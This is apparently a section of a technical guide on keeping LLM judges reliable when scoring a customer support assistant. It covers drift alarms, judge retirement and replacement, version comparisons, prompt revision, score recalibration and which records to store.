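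The running bet uses the conversations that the LLM judge passed. In the original 500, people found defects in 2.4% of these, but with so few cases the true share could be as high as 4.4%. It is safer to bet that the share is now above 4.4%, because a bet that it is above 2.4% could raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) makes a similar case for monitors that ignore harmless changes and respond only when performance becomes clearly worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by combining a few true labels with many automated ones.

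This caution makes the bet slow to detect a change. If 8% of passed conversations became defective, the company would typically need about 240 labels on passed conversations, which would take a little over two weeks to collect. If the share rose to 6.4%, as in the earlier example where the assistant learned to mention the billing team, detection would take about seven weeks. Kleinkop and colleagues found that shorter windows and lower thresholds let a judge recover faster, and that a window of 20 labelled turns did better than one of 50. But they had an immediate human score for every turn, which the company doesn't have.

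When the flag rate rises from 17% to 20%, the company should first re-score the anchors, which takes minutes. If the scores have clearly moved, the company should stop relying on the judge's recent flag rates until it has recalibrated or replaced the judge. If they haven't, the judge may still have changed slightly, but the company should next check whether the rise comes from one topic or from a new mix of topics. If refunds account for most of the rise, people should label about 100 recent refund conversations, including some that the judge passed. Those labels will show whether the assistant is making more mistakes or the judge is misreading a new kind of request.

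## Replacing or recalibrating a judge

If the new labels show that the LLM judge is misreading refund conversations, the company has to repair or replace it. The company may also replace a judge that works well because the provider is retiring the model or a better one has appeared. Either way, it should run the old and new judges on the same conversations before switching, which is possible only while both are available.

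### How long the old judge lasts

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for public models. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and withdrew it on 30 November. GPT-5, the teacher model for How2Judge, and o3, the teacher model for LinkedIn's student, both shut down on 11 December 2026. Access can also end without much warning. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after scoring the Portuguese essays but before scoring the English ones, because the provider had restricted it as a legacy model.

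Anthropic warns that changes to request routing, safety classifiers or sampling can slightly alter a model's behaviour, so a judge can change even when it is pinned to a fixed version. Old settings may not carry over to a new judge. The latest version of Anthropic's API rejects the temperature setting, so a team that ran its old judge at temperature 0 can't do the same with the new one.

### Comparing the two judges

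1. Pin the new judge's version and give it the same rubric and prompt as the old one.
2. Run both judges on the 500 most recent human-labelled conversations, the 100 anchors and about 2,000 random unlabelled conversations.
3. Compare each judge with the human labels, then compare the judges with each other, overall and by topic.
4. Decide whether to recalibrate, rescore old conversations or reject the new judge.
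5. Run both judges on live traffic for a few weeks before switching.

At a fifth of a cent per verdict, the second step costs about $11. Suppose it gives these results on the 500 labelled conversations:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defective conversations flagged | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Sound conversations flagged | 45 of 450 | 27 of 450 |
| Flag rate | 17.0% | 14.4% |
| Net detection rate | 0.70 | 0.84 |
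| Best PPI++ weight | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The new judge makes 32 errors and the old one 55. To test the difference, the company looks only at conversations where exactly one judge is right. Suppose the new judge is right on 45 of these and the old one on 22. Two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. The evidence that the new judge catches more defects is much weaker, because it rests on five conversations. A company with ten candidate judges should choose among them on its tuning conversations and run only the winner on these 500.

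A newer version of a judge may be no better than the old one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges on four datasets. The judges were Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters and four releases of MiniMax M2. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges showed a clear improvement, both from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. None of the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases did, though the datasets were too small to rule out modest gains.

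### Three ways a new judge can differ

Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, which need different responses. Suppose the old judge gives each of four conversations a score out of 10, and the pass mark is 6. The other columns of the table show three possible replacements for that judge.

| Conversation | Old judge | Shifted scale | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
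| A | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

The shifted scale raises every grade by one point. The company can recalibrate by subtracting a point or raising the pass mark to 7, and every decision stays the same.

With the changed order, D falls from first place to third, so no conversion that preserves the order of the old grades can reproduce the new ones. To rank old conversations alongside new ones, the company has to rescore the old ones with the new judge.

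With lost resolution, the judge gives every conversation a 7. No adjustment can separate A from D, so the company shouldn't deploy this judge.

When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, a shift in its scale mostly adds flags or mostly removes them. A change in how it ranks outputs adds some flags and removes others, and a judge that can no longer tell outputs apart flags almost everything or almost nothing.

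### Three version changes on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested three open-weight judges and their successors on 348 machine learning research proposals. The proposals came from conference submissions, so the researchers had human reviewers' scores and lists of verified flaws. They froze the proposals, prompts and model weights, and preregistered the main analyses. The study used 14,882 judge calls, including those for several follow-up experiments.

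Of the 48 proposals used as anchors, 12 were clean, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. Shifts in the table are in standard deviations of the scores, and a positive shift means the new version is stricter.

| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Pairs tied under the new version | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 18% | 37% |
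| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 86% | 59% |

The Qwen change mainly made the scoring more lenient. A straight-line correction fitted on 80 ordinary proposals typically removed about 81% of the average difference. It did little to correct individual proposals' scores, since even a line fitted on all 220 proposals in the main comparison pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how much their scores changed.

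The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals in a different order. It was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third, so the average score changed little. A company that rejected every judge that reordered its outputs would have rejected the one that best matched the human reviewers, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29–0.35 for the other five judges.

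Mistral Small 3.2 largely stopped distinguishing between proposals, giving 93% of them the same score. Zhang and Yang ruled out a parsing fault, and the model still wrote reasons specific to each proposal. When they asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones. Rewording the scoring prompt restored part of the spread in scores. On 48 code-review tasks, the same version worked normally, and its most common score made up only 31% of the total. The failure therefore depended on both the prompt and the task.

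The 59% turnover is less reliable evidence than the 93%. Random selection would replace 70% of the top 30% of proposals, and running the old Mistral version twice replaced 38%. In a follow-up that allowed for this noise, the version change added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Based on the follow-up's figures, Mistral's total turnover was about 34% instead of 59%. With so many tied scores, the selection probably depends heavily on how the ties are broken.

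### Why newer judges aren't reliably stricter

The newer versions of Qwen and Mistral were both more lenient on average, although many teams expect a newer judge to be harsher. Gemma looked stricter on the anchors, but its shift on other proposals was smaller and could be chance. Zhang and Yang later tested two pairs of commercial models on the anchors. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its "flash" model.

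Five pairs are too few to show which direction is more common. The direction seems to depend on the old judge's mistakes. The old Qwen version had scored clean proposals too low, so the improved version was more lenient. The old Gemma version had scored flawed proposals too high, so the improved version was stricter.

Zhang and Yang also checked whether the versions differed because one had more information about the research. Giving both the same factual summary narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and uninformative background facts had at least as large an effect. Adding context to the prompt is therefore unlikely to make a new judge score like the old one.

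### Why anchors can mislead

Anchors can reveal a change in a judge but give a poor estimate of its size on live traffic. Gemma's scores shifted almost three times as much on the anchors as on other proposals, probably because a quarter of the anchors were chosen for being flawed and the new version scored weak work much lower. Anchors can also understate a shift. GPT-5.5's scores shifted by 0.73 standard deviations on the other proposals, and its pass/fail decisions differed from GPT-5.4's on 33% of them, compared with 12.5% of the anchors.

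Correcting scores with a line fitted only on anchors can be worse than leaving them uncorrected. The old Gemma version gave all the anchors scores between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate a slope. The fitted line converted each old point into 2.5 new ones. On other proposals, it increased the average difference from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. The support company should instead fit any correction on its 500 random labelled conversations.

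### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a short audit before deployment. Running two judges twice on 48 anchors takes 192 calls. The team then makes three checks in order:

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge tell outputs apart? | More than half its scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't deploy it |
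| Has the order changed? | The two judges' rankings agree less than each judge's own repeat runs do | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has the scale moved? | The judges disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Recalibrate |

For working judges, about 24 anchors were usually enough if they included both clean and flawed examples. The support company can't apply the first check directly to yes-or-no verdicts, because a working judge passes 83% of its conversations. It should apply the check to the judge's probabilities, or look at the net detection rate.

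The second check may be too sensitive to be useful on its own. Zhang and Yang report repeat runs for four pairs, and all four fail it. These include the Qwen pair, whose change they describe as mainly a shift, and the GPT pair, for which they recommend recalibration. They tested the two commercial pairs with only the other two checks, using thresholds they had fixed in advance.

It makes sense to choose between recalibrating and rescoring based on how the company uses the scores. Recalibration can be enough for an average or a rate, but rankings and decisions about single conversations usually need rescoring. After recalibration, the GPT pair still disagreed on 19% of pass-or-fail decisions, down from 33%.

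### Revising the prompt as traffic changes

Kleinkop and colleagues built PromptOps to repair judges when traffic changes. The system revises the judge's prompt repeatedly as human scores arrive. One component decides when to revise, a second chooses a revision method, a third selects past examples, and a fourth writes and tests new prompts. The revision methods include rewriting the scoring rubric, adding rules and choosing worked examples.

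The researchers tested it with GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 as judges on 500-turn streams in which the mix of human scores changed after turn 214. By default, the system revised the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The table shows the typical error on a five-point scale in one type of stream, with the change relative to the original prompt in brackets.

| Judge and revision method | Just before the change | Just after | After the next revision | After the last revision |
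|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 nano, new rubric | 0.36 (−55%) | 1.10 (+78%) | 1.33 (+106%) | 0.44 (−36%) |
| GPT-5.4 nano, rewritten prompt and examples | 0.37 (−57%) | 0.58 (−14%) | 0.51 (−24%) | 0.52 (−19%) |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 0.37 (−53%) | 0.60 (−29%) | 0.50 (−47%) | 0.38 (−52%) |

By the end of the drift experiment, all 12 combinations of judge and method consistently beat the original prompt, though most had not regained their earlier advantage over it. In the first row, the first revision after the change made things worse, possibly because the system tested its candidate prompts at turn 265 on examples from turns 96–163, all from before the change. A team should test a revised prompt on recent conversations as well as old ones.

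Using more compute didn't reliably reduce error. With Gemma, one method used about 18.7 million tokens per stream, or 37,000 per judged turn, and a larger version used 26.3 million without reducing the error. The best methods also depended on the judge. Of 23 configurations, only two balanced error and compute efficiently on both models, and both were versions of the rubric method.

Human labels would probably be the largest cost in practice. At $18 per item, scoring all 500 turns would cost $9,000. Real labels would also arrive later and contain more mistakes than those in the experiment.

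### Recalibrate, revise or retrain

| Repair | What it needs | What it can fix | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical recalibration | Recent human labels on random conversations | A biased rate or average | Wrong verdicts on single conversations |
| Prompt revision | Examples of errors, and separate labels for testing | Errors that come from unclear instructions | Errors the model can't avoid |
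| Retraining the distilled judge | New labels from a reliable teacher, and human labels for testing | Poor imitation on new traffic | The teacher's own mistakes |

Recalibration is the quickest repair, but it can't restore information the judge no longer provides. Suppose the old judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.55 because it misses a new kind of refund error. With recent labels, PPI++ still gives an unbiased estimate of the defect rate. But even with unlimited judge verdicts, 500 human labels now give only the precision of about 586 labels, down from 727. If the missed errors share a clear cause, such as an outdated refund rule in the prompt, revising the prompt is the natural next step. If the LLM judge handles the new conversations well but the distilled judge doesn't, the company should retrain the distilled judge.

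A judge trained on older models' answers can be trained further on newer answers instead of being retrained from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with three models, and two of them judged the newer answers almost as well as judges trained from scratch on those answers alone. Two of the three also did better on old answers than the freshly trained judges did. These experiments covered only mathematics and one training method.

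If the company replaces the teacher, it also has to relabel the distilled judge's training data and retrain the judge. Relabeling 50,000 conversations would cost about $107. A distilled judge fine-tuned on OpenAI's platform shuts down when its base model does, and OpenAI is ending new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. An open-weight model avoids both limits.

### Linking old and new scores

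Suppose the company switches judges and the defect rate on its dashboard falls from 17% to 14.4%, even though the assistant's true defect rate is still 10%. Adding 2.6 points to every new figure would make it match what the old judge would have reported, but only while the true rate stays at 10%. If the true rate rose to 20%, the old judge would flag 24% of conversations and the new one 22.8%, a difference of only 1.2 points.

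It is safer to correct each judge's rate with human labels from the period it scored, so that both rates estimate what human labelers would find. The company can also use the new judge to rescore stored conversations from before the switch. Rescoring 20,000 of them costs about $43 and gives both periods the same judge, although its error rates may differ on the older conversations.

Sunkavalli tested several ways of linking judges' numerical scores to human marks. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differed by 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Correcting each version's scores by its average error on 100 human-marked essays reduced this gap to about zero on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of trials.

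| Correction, averaged over 12 judges | Typical error on new essays (points) |
|---|---:|
| None | 191 |
| Average error, from 10 marked essays | 167 |
| Average error, from 100 marked essays | 160 |
| Straight line, from 100 marked essays | 154 |
| Matching percentiles, from 100 marked essays | 178 |

Recalibrating with ten essays gave about three-quarters of the improvement that 100 essays gave with the same method. Matching percentiles, which maps the judge's median score to the human median and does the same for other percentiles, did worse because it fitted noise in the small sample.

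Large errors on individual essays remained. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge originally failed 56% of all essays even though humans had given those essays passing marks. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

### Keeping a changed definition separate

Suppose version 2 of the rubric counts a refund reply as defective if it leaves out the deadline. People relabel the 25 refund conversations among the company's 500 old ones and find 15 more defects, so the old defect rate is 10% under version 1 and 13% under version 2. If next month's rate is 13.5% under version 2, the comparable rise is 0.5 points rather than 3.5, and a rise that small could easily be noise.

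The refund anchors need new labels too, since Li's drift test assumes their labels are correct. A rubric's format can also affect how severely judges mark. When Sunkavalli replaced five separate marks with one overall mark for the same essays, the changes in judges' severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations.

The rule that combines several checks needs a version number as well. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of sound conversations, a rule that requires at least one check to fail a conversation will wrongly fail 14% of them, and a rule that requires at least two will wrongly fail 0.7%. If the company has stored each check's verdict, it can recalculate past months under the new rule without calling the judge again.

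For every verdict, the company should store:

- the conversation, its date and the version of the assistant
- the versions of the rubric, prompt, model and combining rule, with the model's settings
- the judge's raw output, and whether the script could read it
- the rule for unreadable output
- the chance that the conversation had of being selected for human labelling

Yang and colleagues had a weak judge debate a stronger one, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But their program had counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and hadn't saved the raw responses, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

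The company should keep these records in its own storage, since hosted tools can be shut down too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts and Evals dashboard. Where possible, the company should avoid changing the judge, the rubric and the assistant in the same week. If it can't avoid this, it should run the old judge with the old rubric on a sample of the new assistant's conversations to measure each change separately.
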